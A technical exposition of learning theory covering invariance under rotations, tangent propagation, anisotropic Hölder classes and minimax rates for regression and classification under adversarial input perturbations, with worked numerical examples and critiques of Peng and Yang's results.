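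If the assumption fails, requiring invariance increases the mean squared error by the variance of the true function within each set, as in the bound for whole orbits. For example, if the probability of a stop sign is 0.9 for the upright image and 0.7 for the tilted one, and the two are equally common, the best constant is 0.8, which adds 0.01 to the mean squared error on unaltered images.

The theorem also shows that every minimiser of the ordinary loss is invariant if every position in each set occurs in the data and the loss satisfies a technical condition. Yang and colleagues rely on this result to explain the improved accuracy on house numbers. But the theorem assumes unlimited data, and under its conditions standard training would reach an invariant function without help. Any gain in accuracy must therefore come from limited data or imperfect training, which the theorem does not cover.

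### What happens if the sets overlap

If two sets overlap, the proof fails, because changing the predictions on one set also affects the other. Suppose the data contain equal numbers of upright 6s and upright 9s, where the 9 is the 6 turned upside down, and an adversary may turn each digit by up to 90° either way. A digit on its side could then have been either a 6 or a 9. Let f estimate the probability that the digit was a 6, and let v be its value for the digit on its side. The worst-case squared error is at least (1 − v)² for the 6 and v² for the 9. The average of these two bounds is smallest at v = ½, where it equals ¼.

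A function that always outputs ½ achieves this minimum. So does one that outputs 1 for an upright 6, 0 for an upright 9, ½ for a digit on its side, and intermediate values at the angles between. The second function is not constant on either set, and its ordinary loss is 0, compared with ¼ for the first. Both conclusions of the theorems fail here, because the second function minimises the worst-case loss but is outside V, and the first has a higher ordinary loss than necessary.

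Yang and colleagues explain that robustness to pixel noise can reduce accuracy, while robustness to rotation does not, because each image has its own ball of permitted noise and the balls of different images can overlap. The contrast is weaker in practice, because the training search for rotations also uses a range centred on each image. The theorems describe rotations well if the images that occur fall into clearly separate groups, as digits roughly do. They describe aerial photographs less well, because these can occur at any angle. For these photographs, the transformation set is the whole orbit, and the condition is again invariance under the group.

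The theory treats an image as a continuous picture and assumes that its pixel values determine that picture completely, so that software could rotate it without loss. Yang and colleagues call this assumption technical and say it typically holds in practice, but when they explain why their software has to blend neighbouring pixels, they say it generally fails. A photograph rotated by 10° and back is slightly blurred and has lost its corners, so the sets used in training only approximate those in the theorems.

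### Zero slope along the orbit

The weakest condition, also the oldest of those used to train networks, applies to the function's derivatives with respect to small distortions of its input. In *Tangent Prop*, Simard, Victorri and colleagues (1991) trained a network to have chosen values of these derivatives. The chosen value is zero for a distortion that the network should ignore.

The tangent vector t(x) is the direction in which x starts to move along its orbit. In the plane, a rotation by φ takes x to

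(x₁·cos φ − x₂·sin φ, x₁·sin φ + x₂·cos φ)

Differentiating with respect to φ at φ = 0 gives t(x) = (−x₂, x₁), which is perpendicular to x. The condition that f does not start to change is

−x₂·∂f/∂x₁ + x₁·∂f/∂x₂ = 0

For f = r², the left side is −2x₁x₂ + 2x₁x₂ = 0, so the condition holds everywhere. For f = x₁, the left side is −x₂, so the condition holds only where x₂ = 0.

If the condition holds at every point of a circle, f is constant on the circle and therefore invariant under all rotations. But training can impose the condition only at the training examples, which is much weaker. On the unit circle, the function cos(12θ) has zero slope at θ = 0, yet it falls from 1 to −1 within 15°. Zero slope at an upright image therefore does not rule out errors at scattered angles, like those in the image experiments.

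*Semi-supervised Learning with GANs* (2017) gives the training penalty as

sum over examples xᵢ and tangent vectors t of ‖J(xᵢ)·t‖²

where J(xᵢ) is the table of derivatives of each output with respect to each input. The product J(xᵢ)·t is the rate at which the outputs change along t. Simard and colleagues found the tangent vectors by shifting and rotating images slightly, whereas the 2017 paper estimates them with a learned image generator. That approach could in principle extend to changes without a formula. The cost of the penalty grows in proportion to the number of transformations, as *Invariant backpropagation* (2015) points out. The example it cites from Simard and colleagues used five: two shifts, two changes of scale and a rotation.

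A tangent vector describes a small rotation well and a large one badly. The linear approximation replaces the rotated point by x + φ·t(x), with φ in radians. The distance between this and the true rotated point is

r·√((1 − cos φ)² + (φ − sin φ)²)

| Rotation | Error as a share of r | Error as a share of the distance moved |
|---|---|---|
| 5° | 0.4% | 4.4% |
| 15° | 3.4% | 13.1% |
| 30° | 13.6% | 26.3% |

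The approximation error grows roughly with the square of the angle, so it is about 36 times as large at 30° as at 5°. The approximation also moves the point away from the origin, so at 30° the invariant function r² is 27% larger at the approximate point than at the true one.

For images, the approximation is usually worse because pixel values can rise and fall many times during one movement. Simard, Le Cun and Denker give the example of a 3 that moves upwards, whose top middle pixel switches between black and white three times. For rotation, if the brightness around a circle in the picture is a·cos(kθ) + b·sin(kθ), it rises and falls k times per turn, and rotating the picture by φ rotates the pair (a, b) by kφ. With k = 6, a 5° rotation of the picture has the same error as a 30° rotation in the plane, 13.6%. A 30° rotation of the picture corresponds to a half-turn in the plane, and the error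 is 372%. Blurring the image first makes the approximation more accurate by reducing fine detail, but it also removes information.

The condition at a single point also limits how much f changes over a range of angles if we bound how quickly the slope can change. Suppose f has zero slope at x and its second derivative with respect to the angle is at most M in absolute value. A rotation by φ can then change f by at most M·φ²/2, which is 0.004·M at 5° and 0.137·M at 30°. f can still vary a little along the orbit, and the bound is tighter when f is smoother in that direction.

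## How is direction-dependent smoothness written as a class of functions?

A function can vary with an input without being very sensitive to it. Hölder classes describe degrees of sensitivity by limiting how much the output can change for a step of a given length. The limit can be the same in every direction or different along each coordinate.

### Isotropic and anisotropic Hölder classes

The isotropic class has the same limit in every direction. For an exponent β of at most 1 and a constant L, it contains every function f on the cube [0, 1]^d such that, for all x and z,

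|f(x) − f(z)| ≤ L·‖x − z‖^β

where ‖x − z‖ is the ordinary distance. If β is greater than 1, the class limits the derivatives instead. For β = 1.5, for example, the first derivatives of f must satisfy the inequality with exponent 0.5.

The anisotropic class that Peng and Yang use gives each coordinate its own exponent βᵢ, which is at most 1, and its own positive constant Lᵢ:

|f(x) − f(z)| ≤ L₁·|x₁ − z₁|^β₁ + … + L_d·|x_d − z_d|^β_d

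If x and z differ in only one coordinate, only that coordinate's term remains in the inequality. Conversely, if f satisfies the limit for each coordinate separately, it satisfies the whole inequality, because we can get from x to z by changing one coordinate at a time and adding up the changes in f. The inequality is therefore equivalent to d separate limits, one for each coordinate.

The function √x₁ + 0.1·x₂ − 0.5 belongs to the class with exponents ½ and 1 and constants 1 and 0.1, because √a − √b is at most √(a − b) whenever a ≥ b ≥ 0.

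Bertin (2004) points out in *Asymptotically exact minimax estimation in sup-norm for anisotropic Hölder classes* that setting all the exponents equal does not quite give back the isotropic class. If all exponents and constants are 1 and both inputs of a two-variable function grow by 0.1, the function can change by at most 0.2 in the anisotropic class and 0.141 in the isotropic one. These limits differ by at most a constant factor, so the difference does not affect an estimator's convergence rate.

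### What the exponent and the constant control

Suppose we know f at one point and plot the highest and lowest values it can take as one coordinate changes. If β = 1, the limits are straight lines that form a wedge, so the slope of f cannot exceed L. If β = ½, the limits are curves that leave the point vertically and then flatten, so f can be infinitely steep at the point, as √x₁ is at zero.

| Length of step | Limit for β = ½, L = 1 | Limit for β = 1, L = 1 | Limit for β = 1, L = 0.1 |
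|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The exponent β controls how fast the limit on the change in f shrinks as the step gets shorter. Making the step 100 times shorter divides the limit by 100 if β = 1, but only by 10 if β = ½. The constant L scales the limit by the same factor at every step length. A higher exponent does not always mean a lower limit, because the constants may differ. For any step longer than 0.04, the limit is higher with β = 1 and L = 5 than with β = ½ and L = 1.

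The exponents in this inequality are at most 1 because a larger exponent would force f to be constant along that coordinate. Suppose β = 2 and L = 1. If we divide the interval from 0 to 1 into 100 steps, f can change by at most 0.01² = 0.0001 in each step, or 0.01 in total. With a million steps, the total change is at most 0.000001, and this bound approaches zero as the number of steps grows.

### The rate without perturbations

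The exponents determine how quickly an estimator can learn f from clean data. To estimate f(x), we can average the outcomes of the training inputs in a box around x. The width of the box along coordinate i is the bandwidth hᵢ. Ignoring constants, the average has two sources of error:

- The inputs in the box are not exactly at x, which causes a bias of up to h₁^β₁ + … + h_d^β_d.
- If the training inputs are spread fairly evenly, the box contains about n·h₁·…·h_d of them, so the noise in the average has a variance of 1/(n·h₁·…·h_d).

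A wider box has more bias and less noise. The largest term dominates the bias, so if one term is smaller than the others, we can widen the box along that coordinate and reduce the noise at little cost. The best choice makes all the terms equal to some number ε:

hᵢ^βᵢ = ε, so hᵢ = ε^(1/βᵢ)

The volume of the box is then

h₁·…·h_d = ε^(1/β₁ + … + 1/β_d) = ε^(d/β̄)

where β̄ = d / (1/β₁ + … + 1/β_d) is the harmonic mean of the exponents. Setting the squared bias equal to the variance gives

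ε² = 1 / (n·ε^(d/β̄)), so ε = n^(−β̄/(2β̄ + d))

For β₁ = ½ and β₂ = 1, the sum of the 1/βᵢ is 3, β̄ is 2/3 and ε is n^(−1/5). With n = 100,000 examples, ε is 0.1, h₁ is 0.01 and h₂ is 0.1. The box is a tenth as wide along x₁, where f can be steep, as it is along x₂. It contains about 100,000 × 0.001 = 100 examples, and averaging them reduces a noise standard deviation of 1 to 0.1, the same size as the bias.

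Peng and Yang's simulations with this function also use h₁ = n^(−2/5), but they set h₂ to n^(−1/3) instead of n^(−1/5). They say these bandwidths achieve the best rate. By this calculation, however, the narrower box contains too few examples for that rate, and its noise shrinks only as n^(−2/15).

Solving for n shows that an error of ε requires ε raised to the power −(2 + 1/β₁ + … + 1/β_d) examples. Each coordinate adds 1/βᵢ to the sum in the exponent, and rough coordinates add the most.

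| What we know about f(x₁, x₂) | Sum of 1/βᵢ | Error | Examples for an error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent ½ along both | 4 | n^(−1/6) | 1,000,000 |
| Exponent ½ along x₁, 1 along x₂ | 3 | n^(−1/5) | 100,000 |
| Exponent 1 along both | 2 | n^(−1/4) | 10,000 |
| Invariant to x₁, exponent 1 along x₂ | 1 | n^(−1/3) | 1,000 |

This calculation is for the error at a single input. The sup-norm loss is the largest error over all inputs, and this is where a logarithm enters. In the example, 1,000 separate boxes fit into the domain, and their errors are nearly independent. The largest of M independent normal errors is roughly √(2·log M) times their standard deviation, or 3.7 times for M = 1,000. The number of boxes grows as a power of n, so log M is proportional to log n and the variance that matters is (log n)/(n·h₁·…·h_d). Bertin and Rivoirard, in *Maxiset in sup-norm for kernel estimators*,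 prove that the noise of such estimators is at least this large when all the bandwidths are equal. Balancing the two errors again gives

ε = ((log n)/n)^(β̄/(2β̄ + d))

For 100,000 examples, this raises ε from 0.10 to 0.16.

This is the minimax rate, the rate at which the worst-case error of the best possible estimator shrinks. Charles Stone proved it for isotropic classes in 1982. Peng and Yang cite 1986 work by Lucien Birgé among their sources for the anisotropic class. Bertin proved the sup-norm rate for that class in 2004 and found the exact constant in front of it. Both results are for an idealised form of regression in which the noise is spread continuously over the inputs. With exponents ½ and 1, bias makes up as much as three fifths of the largest error of Bertin's best estimator, and noise makes up the rest.

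To show that no estimator can do better, Bertin considers functions with a bump in each of many separate boxes, pointing either up or down. In the example, a bump about 0.1 high sits in a box with about 100 examples, whose average also has noise of about 0.1, so the data often leave it unclear whether the bump points up or down. With so many boxes, any estimator is almost certainly badly wrong in at least one, and the sup-norm loss is the largest error anywhere.

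The bandwidths depend on the exponents and constants, which are rarely known in practice. *Sharp adaptive estimation for d-dimensional classes* constructs estimators for when the class itself is unknown and derives exactly how large their worst-case sup-norm error must be in large samples.

### Invariance as a zero constant

If L₁ = 0, f is invariant to x₁, because the right side of the inequality is zero for any two inputs that differ only in x₁. An estimator can then average over the whole range of x₁, which removes a dimension from the problem and the term 1/β₁ from the sum.

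Raising β₁ to 1 does not have this effect. The function f(x) = x₁ satisfies the inequality with β₁ = 1 and L₁ = 1, but it still increases from 0 to 1 as x₁ increases from 0 to 1. The term 1/β₁ is still 1, which is why the table lists 10,000 examples for exponent 1 along both coordinates and 1,000 for invariance to x₁.

Classes that limit higher derivatives allow larger exponents. As β₁ grows, 1/β₁ approaches zero, and f becomes almost as easy to learn as an invariant function, but it can still vary with x₁. For example, f(x) = x₁ has derivatives of every order, and a perturbation of 0.1 in x₁ changes it by 0.1.

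Peng and Yang require every constant to be positive, so their class includes L₁ = 0 only as a limiting case. To see what a small constant does, we can keep the constants in the calculation and set Lᵢ·hᵢ^βᵢ = ε. The bandwidth becomes

hᵢ = (ε/Lᵢ)^(1/βᵢ)

A smaller Lᵢ makes the box wider along coordinate i. When Lᵢ ≤ ε, the box covers the whole range of coordinate i, so the estimate doesn't depend on that coordinate.

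For example, √x₁ + 0.1·x₂ − 0.5 changes by at most 0.1 over the whole range of x₂. An estimator that ignores x₂ has an error from noise and x₁ of about n^(−1/4), which falls to 0.1 at 10,000 examples. Until then, ignoring x₂ adds little error, but with more examples the resulting bias becomes the larger error. The minimax rate does not reflect this, because it describes what happens as n grows with the constants fixed.

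The class also depends on the choice of coordinates. The function √(x₁ + x₂) does not change if x₁ rises and x₂ falls by the same amount. But it has exponent ½ along both axes, so it counts as rough in every direction, and the error is n^(−1/6). If we used x₁ + x₂ as a coordinate, the function would depend on that coordinate alone, and the error would be n^(−1/4).

### Neural networks on anisotropic classes

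A neural network could in principle learn suitable coordinates from the data. *Deep learning is adaptive to intrinsic dimensionality of model smoothness* (Suzuki and Nitanda, 2019) studies this for anisotropic Besov spaces, which also give each direction its own exponent. These spaces measure the changes in f by averaging their pth powers over all inputs, so when p is small, f can have a few spikes or jumps. The Hölder condition roughly corresponds to p = ∞, which limits the largest change.

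Suzuki and Nitanda prove that the deep network that best fits the data has a mean squared error of about n^(−2β̄/(2β̄ + d)), apart from a factor of (log n)³. This is the square of the error in the box calculation, and no estimator can achieve a better rate. The theorem assumes that training finds the best network of a given size with a limited number of non-zero weights. They acknowledge that this is a combinatorial search and that they do not study how to carry it out.

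They also show that linear estimators (those whose predictions are weighted sums of the training outcomes, such as kernel ridge regression and nearest-neighbour averages) do worse in two situations. The first is when p is below 2, so the function may be much rougher in some places than in others. The second is when the function is smooth in suitable coordinates that the estimator has to find. For example, suppose f depends on a single weighted sum of 100 inputs, with exponent 2 and p = 1. Reducing the mean squared error by a factor of 100 then takes about 316 times as many examples with a deep network, but at least 8,400 times as many with a linear estimator.

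Neither situation applies to Peng and Yang's class, where p is effectively infinite and the smooth directions are the coordinate axes. Bertin's optimal estimator is linear, so a neural network can improve on the best linear estimator's rate only if the class describes the function poorly.

*Nonparametric regression for repeated measurements with deep neural networks* (Yan and Yao, 2023) proves a similar rate for anisotropic Hölder functions and ordinary fully connected networks, with no limit on the number of non-zero weights. The rate holds even if training does not find the best network, as long as the training loss is close enough to the lowest possible. But the bound has a large logarithmic factor. For exponents ½ and 1 and 100,000 examples, the main term is 0.01 and the logarithmic factor, (log n)^3.2, is about 2,500. The bound on the mean squared error is then about 25 times an unknown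 constant, which is of little use at that sample size.

In both theorems, the size of the network depends on the exponents. *Posterior and variational inference for deep neural networks with heavy-tailed weights* (Castillo and Egels, 2024) avoids this with a Bayesian method, which starts from a probability distribution over the weights and updates it with the data. The starting distribution makes nearly all weights tiny but has heavy tails, so a few weights can become large where needed to fit the data. The network's size depends only on n and the number of inputs. The paper proves that, even though the method does not use the exponents, the updated distribution concentrates near the true function at almost the best rate for anisotropic Besov spaces.

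This network would be impractical to build because, for 100,000 examples, it has more than 100 billion weights, whose typical starting size is below 10⁻⁵⁷. The theorem also requires p to be below 2 and the sum of the 1/βᵢ to be below p. In Peng and Yang's class, every 1/βᵢ is at least 1, so with two or more inputs the sum is at least 2 and the theorem does not apply.

All three results on networks concern the mean squared error, so they do not guarantee a small adversarial sup-norm loss.

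## How much error is unavoidable under perturbations in given directions?

Perturbations cause errors even for someone who knows the regression function exactly, because different original inputs can lead to the same perturbed input. In their first paper, Peng and Yang calculate the smallest possible loss in this situation, called the ideal adversarial loss. They prove that the minimax rate under perturbation is the sum of the standard minimax rate on clean inputs and the largest ideal adversarial loss of any function in the class. Earlier minimax results under perturbation covered only special cases, such as linear regression.

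### The loss when the function is known

Suppose an estimator receives the perturbed input x′. The original input x satisfies x + δ = x′ for some δ in Δ, so it lies somewhere in the set

x′ − Δ = {x′ − δ : δ in Δ}

apart from any points outside the domain. The estimator cannot tell which of these points was the original, so it has to return one number for all of them. Let M(x′) and m(x′) be the highest and lowest values of f on the set. If the estimator returns v, its largest error is the larger of |M(x′) − v| and |m(x′) − v|. The best choice of v is the midpoint of M(x′) and m(x′), which leaves an error of half the difference between them. The ideal adversarial loss is the largest such error:

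L*(f) = ½ · sup over x′ of [M(x′) − m(x′)]

The same argument, with true values of 1 and 0, gives the bound of ½ for a digit that may have been scanned upside down.

In the earlier example, f = √x₁ + 0.1·x₂ − 0.5, suppose x₁ can move by up to 0.1 either way. If the estimator receives x₁ = 0.1, the original x₁ was between 0 and 0.2, so √x₁ was between 0 and 0.447. Using the midpoint, 0.224, in place of √x₁ limits the error to 0.224. An estimator equal to f uses √0.1 = 0.316, so its error is 0.316 if the original x₁ was 0. The true regression function is therefore not the best estimator for perturbed inputs. The loss of f is at most twice the ideal loss, because f(x′) always lies between m(x′) and M(x′).

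| Permitted change | Loss of an estimator equal to f | Ideal loss |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ by up to 0.1, either way | 0.316 | 0.224 |
| x₁ by up to 0.1, upwards only | 0.316 | 0.158 |
| x₂ by up to 0.1, either way | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Both by up to 0.1, either way | 0.326 | 0.234 |
| x₁ by up to 0.4 and x₂ by up to 0.025 | 0.635 | 0.450 |
| x₁ by up to 0.025 and x₂ by up to 0.4 | 0.198 | 0.152 |

The ideal loss depends on the full width of the perturbation set, not on how far a single input can move. If x₁ can only increase, its original value was no higher than the value the estimator received, which halves the range of possible original values.

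If f is continuous, the ideal loss shrinks to zero along with Δ. If f has a jump that perturbations can cross, it does not. Peng and Yang say this of any jump, but it is false when perturbations cannot cross the jump. For example, if f equals 1 when x₁ exceeds ½ and 0 otherwise, the ideal loss is ½ when x₁ can change, however slightly, and zero when only x₂ can change.

### From one function to a class

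Write c(x′) for the midpoint of M(x′) and m(x′). The point of an interval furthest from a number v is half the interval's length plus |midpoint − v| away from v. The loss of any estimator f̂ is therefore

L(f, f̂) = sup over x′ of [ |c(x′) − f̂(x′)| + ½(M(x′) − m(x′)) ]

We can bound the minimax risk from above by starting with an estimator whose error on clean inputs never exceeds e. Its highest and lowest values on x′ − Δ are within e of M(x′) and m(x′), so their midpoint is within e of c(x′). An estimator that returns this midpoint has a loss of at most e + L*(f).

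For the lower bound, no estimator can have an adversarial loss below L*(f), by definition. Its adversarial loss also can't be below its ordinary sup-norm loss, because the adversary may leave the input unchanged. The adversarial loss is therefore at least half the sum of L*(f) and the ordinary sup-norm loss.

If we average over samples and take the worst function in the class, these bounds put the minimax risk under perturbation between half of this sum and the whole of it:

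minimax risk on clean inputs + largest L*(f) in the class

Peng and Yang state the result as an equality of rates, but their proof gives this factor of two. The proof assumes only that Δ is the same for every input, and nothing about the smoothness of f, the noise or the shape of Δ. Suppose an estimator of √x₁ + 0.1·x₂ − 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.05 on clean inputs. When x₁ can move by 0.1, the midpoint method has a loss of at most 0.274, and no estimator can have a loss below 0.224.

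The result describes a whole class of functions, and its two terms can come from different functions in that class. A function that is hard to learn may vary little within Δ, while a steep straight line varies a lot but is easy to learn. For many functions in the class, the unavoidable error is much smaller than the minimax risk.

### Equal smoothness in every direction

To get a rate for a particular class, we need its standard rate and its largest ideal loss. For the isotropic Hölder class with exponent β, Peng and Yang combine Stone's standard rate with a calculation of the ideal loss. The minimax rate is

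((log n)/n)^(β/(2β + d)) + r^min(1, β)

where r is the greatest distance between two members of Δ. They assume normal noise, inputs spread fairly evenly over the cube, and a Δ that contains the line segment between two of its most distant members.

The exponent of r is at most 1 because even a very smooth function, such as f(x) = x₁, can have a slope. The table illustrates this for two inputs and a million examples, with all constants set to 1. The last column gives the value of r at which the perturbation term equals the standard term.

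| Exponent β | Standard term | Takeover value of r |
|---|---|---|
| ½ | 0.155 | 0.024 |
| 1 | 0.061 | 0.061 |
| 2 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| 4 | 0.011 | 0.011 |

Up to β = 1, smoother functions tolerate larger perturbations before the rate gets worse. Above β = 1, the error from a given perturbation stays the same while the standard term keeps shrinking, so a smaller perturbation is enough for its error to dominate. Functions with β = 4 still have the lowest total error in the table for any given r of at most 1, so their low takeover value does not mean that they are more fragile.

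The direction of the longest segment in Δ does not affect the rate. Peng and Yang conclude that the norm defining a ball does not affect it either, which is true if we treat the number of inputs d as a constant. But doing so can hide a large factor. The diagonal of a cube is √d times as long as its side, or about 518 times as long for a photograph with 268,000 pixel values.

### Different smoothness along each coordinate

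In the anisotropic class, let rᵢ be the width of Δ along coordinate i, meaning the largest difference between the ith coordinates of two of its members. The minimax rate is

((log n)/n)^(β̄/(2β̄ + d)) + max over i of rᵢ^βᵢ

where β̄ is again the harmonic mean of the exponents. Two points of x′ − Δ differ by at most rᵢ along coordinate i. By the definition of the class, the values of f at those points differ by at most

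L₁·r₁^β₁ + … + L_d·r_d^β_d

Up to constants, this sum equals its largest term. For the lower bound, let j be the coordinate with the largest rᵢ^βᵢ. The function Lⱼ·xⱼ^βⱼ belongs to the class and varies by Lⱼ·rⱼ^βⱼ within the perturbation set. Since this function depends on only one coordinate, the rate depends only on the widths of Δ, so a thin diagonal segment gives the same rate as the whole rectangle around it.

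Suppose two inputs have exponents β₁ = 1 and β₂ = ½, so x₁ is now the smooth coordinate and x₂ the rough one. The harmonic mean is 2/3 and the standard term is ((log n)/n)^(1/5). With a million examples and all constants set to 1, that is 0.107. A perturbation of width 0.05 adds 0.05 along x₁ and √0.05 = 0.224 along x₂. In the isotropic class with exponent 2/3, which has the same standard term, it adds 0.05^(2/3) = 0.136 in either direction. The table gives the sum of the standard and perturbation terms for several widths.

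| Width of the perturbation | Anisotropic, along x₁ | Anisotropic, along x₂ | Isotropic, exponent 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.108 | 0.138 | 0.117 |
| 0.01 | 0.117 | 0.207 | 0.153 |
| 0.05 | 0.157 | 0.330 | 0.242 |
| 0.2 | 0.307 | 0.554 | 0.449 |

The perturbation term overtakes the standard term at a width of 0.107 along x₁ but at only 0.011 along x₂. More data helps most below these widths, where the standard term is larger. Increasing the number of examples from a million to a billion reduces the standard term from 0.107 to 0.029. At a width of 0.05, this halves the total along x₁, from 0.157 to 0.079, but reduces the total along x₂ by less than a quarter, from 0.330 to 0.253.

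The figures are only approximate, because the rate omits the constants Lᵢ and the factor of ½ in the ideal loss. For example, for the function √x₁ + 0.1·x₂ − 0.5, where x₂ is the smooth coordinate, a perturbation of width 0.2 along x₂ has an ideal loss of 0.01. With the constants set to 1, the perturbation term is 0.2, which is twenty times as large.

Peng and Yang's simulations agree with the general shape of the theory. As the perturbations grew, the measured loss for √(x₁·x₂) rose steeply at first and then more slowly, like a square root. For the distance from the centre of the square, it rose roughly linearly. In the simulations with rectangles, strong perturbations raised the loss much more along the steeper coordinate than along the other. However, Peng and Yang measured the loss at 100 random points in each run, which can miss the worst point.

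### A condition that is too weak

Peng and Yang also compare the two classes when the adversary can change only x₁, by up to q in either direction. They assume that x₁ is smoother than average, so that β₁ exceeds β̄, and that q is at least of the order of

((log n)/n)^(1/(2β̄ + d))

They conclude that the minimax rate is q^β̄ for the isotropic class with exponent β̄ and a much faster q^β₁ for the anisotropic class.

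Their condition on q is the right one for the isotropic class, because it ensures that q^β̄ is at least as large as the standard term. But q^β₁ is smaller than q^β̄, so the standard term can still dominate in the anisotropic class. In the example with a million examples, the condition allows q = 0.035. The perturbation term along x₁ is then 0.035, only a third of the standard term. The discrepancy is not just a constant factor, since with 10¹² examples the standard term at the threshold is eleven times the perturbation term. For the rate to be q^β₁, q must be at least of the order of

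((log n)/n)^(β̄/(β₁·(2β̄ + d)))

which is 0.107 in the example.

The mistake affects only this comparison, not the theorem behind it. Under changes to a smoother-than-average coordinate, the anisotropic class never has the slower rate, because q^β₁ is at most q^β̄ when q is at most 1. But its advantage is modest just above Peng and Yang's threshold. At q = 0.035, the totals are 0.142 for the anisotropic class and 0.213 for the isotropic one, and they remain of the same order however large the sample.

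### Average errors and sets that differ by input

The sup-norm loss depends on the single worst input, and the theorem requires the same Δ everywhere. Peng and Yang's second paper relaxes both restrictions for isotropic classes. If A(x) is again the set of possible replacements for input x, the risk is the average of

sup over x′ in A(X) of |f̂(x′) − f(X)|^q

where q is now a power, not a distance. Setting q = 1 gives the mean absolute error under perturbation, and q = 2 gives the mean squared error. If r is the furthest that any input can move, the minimax rate is

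n^(−qβ/(2β + d)) + r^(q·min(1, β))

The logarithm disappears because a few places with unusually bad noise hardly affect an average. The first paper left open whether its upper bound for the mean squared error, which includes a logarithm, was the best possible, and this result settles the question. For two input variables, β = 1 and a million examples, the standard term is 0.032 for the absolute error and 0.061 for the sup-norm loss.

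Averaging does not reduce the order of the perturbation term. The function √x₁ is steep only near zero. A step of 0.01 changes it by 0.1 there but by only about 0.01 on average, so it cannot be used to prove the lower bound for average errors. Peng and Yang instead use a function that repeats the steep part across the domain. For β up to 1, it consists of waves of length 8r. Each wave is flat for 2r, rises over the next 2r, is flat again and then falls. In their plot, where β = ½ and r = 0.02, six waves fit between 0 and 1, and each is 0.2 high.

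An estimator that follows these waves lets the adversary move many inputs to places where the estimate is much higher or lower, while one that smooths them out is inaccurate even on clean inputs. Peng and Yang add small bumps to the waves, so one construction accounts for both terms of the rate. Lower-bound proofs usually add the bumps to a function that is zero everywhere, which is too flat to create this dilemma.

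The lower bound also requires the sets A(x) to satisfy a condition that Peng and Yang call "shift-in-at-least-one-direction". There must be a single direction v along which the adversary can move every input over a stretch proportional to r, except where the edge of the domain prevents this. The sets can otherwise have almost any shape. The definition as printed allows a stretch of length zero, but the proof needs a positive length.

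Some such condition is necessary. Suppose one input in a million can move by 0.5 and the others cannot move at all. Then r is 0.5, but the perturbations barely change the average error. The upper bound holds without the condition, so r^(q·min(1, β)) still limits the increase in error here, but it greatly overstates that increase.

Rotation about a point does not satisfy the condition, because it moves different inputs in different directions. For example, a small anticlockwise rotation in the plane moves a point to the right of the centre upwards and a point above the centre to the left. The upper bound still applies to rotations, but the condition fails, so this theorem does not show that the error is unavoidable.

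The direction v does not appear in the rate. If v changes, we can rotate the waves to match it, and the rotated function stays in the isotropic class because the class has the same limits in every direction. In an anisotropic class, rotating the waves could make the function steep along a coordinate where the class requires it to be smooth. Peng and Yang note that the direction may matter in this case and cite their earlier sup-norm result, but they do not prove a rate for average errors there.

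The average adversarial risk is related to a method of training. Let T be the mean squared prediction error on clean inputs plus the largest squared change in the output over A(X), averaged over X. T is the squared-error version of the training objective that penalises changes in the output, with weight λ = 1. The adversarial risk for q = 2 lies between (T − σ²)/5 and 2(T − σ²), where σ² is the average squared noise. A low T − σ² therefore implies a low adversarial risk, and vice versa.

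### Follow-up work

Peng and Yang co-wrote three follow-up papers from 2026, so these extend the theory without checking it independently. Outside confirmation matters less for the main theorem than it would for an experimental result, because the proof is short and the standard rates come from other researchers. Independent work by Imaizumi (2023), *Sup-Norm Convergence of Deep Neural Network Estimator for Nonparametric Regression*, proves that a form of adversarial training lets neural networks reach the standard sup-norm rate for isotropic classes. It measures the loss on clean inputs, so it bears only on the standard term.

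Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, find the same two-term form for Sobolev classes, which limit the average size of a function's derivatives instead of their largest size. With s derivatives, the minimax rate for the mean squared error is

n^(−2s/(2s + d)) + r^(2·min(1, s))

The result covers classes with s below d/2, where some functions have infinitely high peaks. A sup-norm loss would be infinite for such functions, so the rate depends on averaging the loss over inputs.

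The unavoidable error is larger if the estimator must fit every training outcome exactly, as large neural networks often nearly do. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (Peng and Yang, 2026) proves this for perturbations within a ball of radius r. The adversary can move an input onto the noisiest training example within reach, where the estimate includes all of that example's noise. When n·r^d is small, this noise adds a term of order n·r^d to the mean squared error.

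For two input variables, β = 1 and a million examples, the standard term is 0.001. The ordinary perturbation term, r², reaches this level at r = 0.032. The extra term, n·r², reaches it at r = 0.00003, about a thousand times smaller. At r = 0.001, a typical ball contains a few training examples, and the error is of the same order as the noise variance. At this radius, a larger sample increases the error because more noisy examples fall inside the ball.

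This extra error depends on the shape of the perturbation set. Peng and Yang's simplest example of an exact fit is an accurate estimator altered only at the training inputs. In two or more dimensions, the probability is zero that changing one given coordinate of a random input will turn it into a training input. Perturbations along that coordinate alone would therefore add nothing to this estimator's average error beyond the ordinary perturbation term. A neural network's spikes around its training examples have some width, so such perturbations could reach them and still add to its error.

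Small changes in a classifier's estimated probability change the predicted label only near the boundary between labels. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, assume that the probability of one label has different smoothness along each coordinate, and let the adversary move an input anywhere within a ball of radius r. They subtract the error of the best possible classifier on clean inputs from a classifier's error under perturbation. Up to a factor of two, the difference is the classifier's excess error on clean inputs plus the probability that an input is close enough to the boundary for the adversary to change its label.

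The rate also depends on how many inputs have a probability near one half. Suppose the share of inputs whose probability is within t of one half is at most proportional to t. If the least smooth coordinate has exponent ½, the perturbation term is r^(2/3), which is 0.136 for r = 0.05. With exponents 1 and ½ and a million examples, the standard term is only 0.004. Raising the first exponent from 1 to 2 lowers the standard term to 0.002 but leaves the perturbation term at 0.136, because a ball includes the least smooth direction. In the worst case, the perturbation term remains even if the classifier's designer knows the true probabilities.

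## Which estimators come close to that unavoidable error?

Under the adversarial sup-norm loss, an estimator that is accurate at every clean input is close to the best possible, because perturbations add at most twice the ideal adversarial loss to its error. Knowing the perturbation set often makes it possible to reduce this added loss. When the set is unknown, training data from several different conditions helps.

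### The plug-in estimator

Peng and Yang's first paper turns the midpoint rule for a known function into a practical method, the plug-in estimator. The first step is to fit an ordinary estimator f̃ to the clean data. Then, for each input x′ that arrives, the method finds the highest and lowest values of f̃ on x′ − Δ, the set of possible original inputs, and returns their midpoint:

f̂(x′) = ½·(max of f̃ over x′ − Δ + min of f̃ over x′ − Δ)

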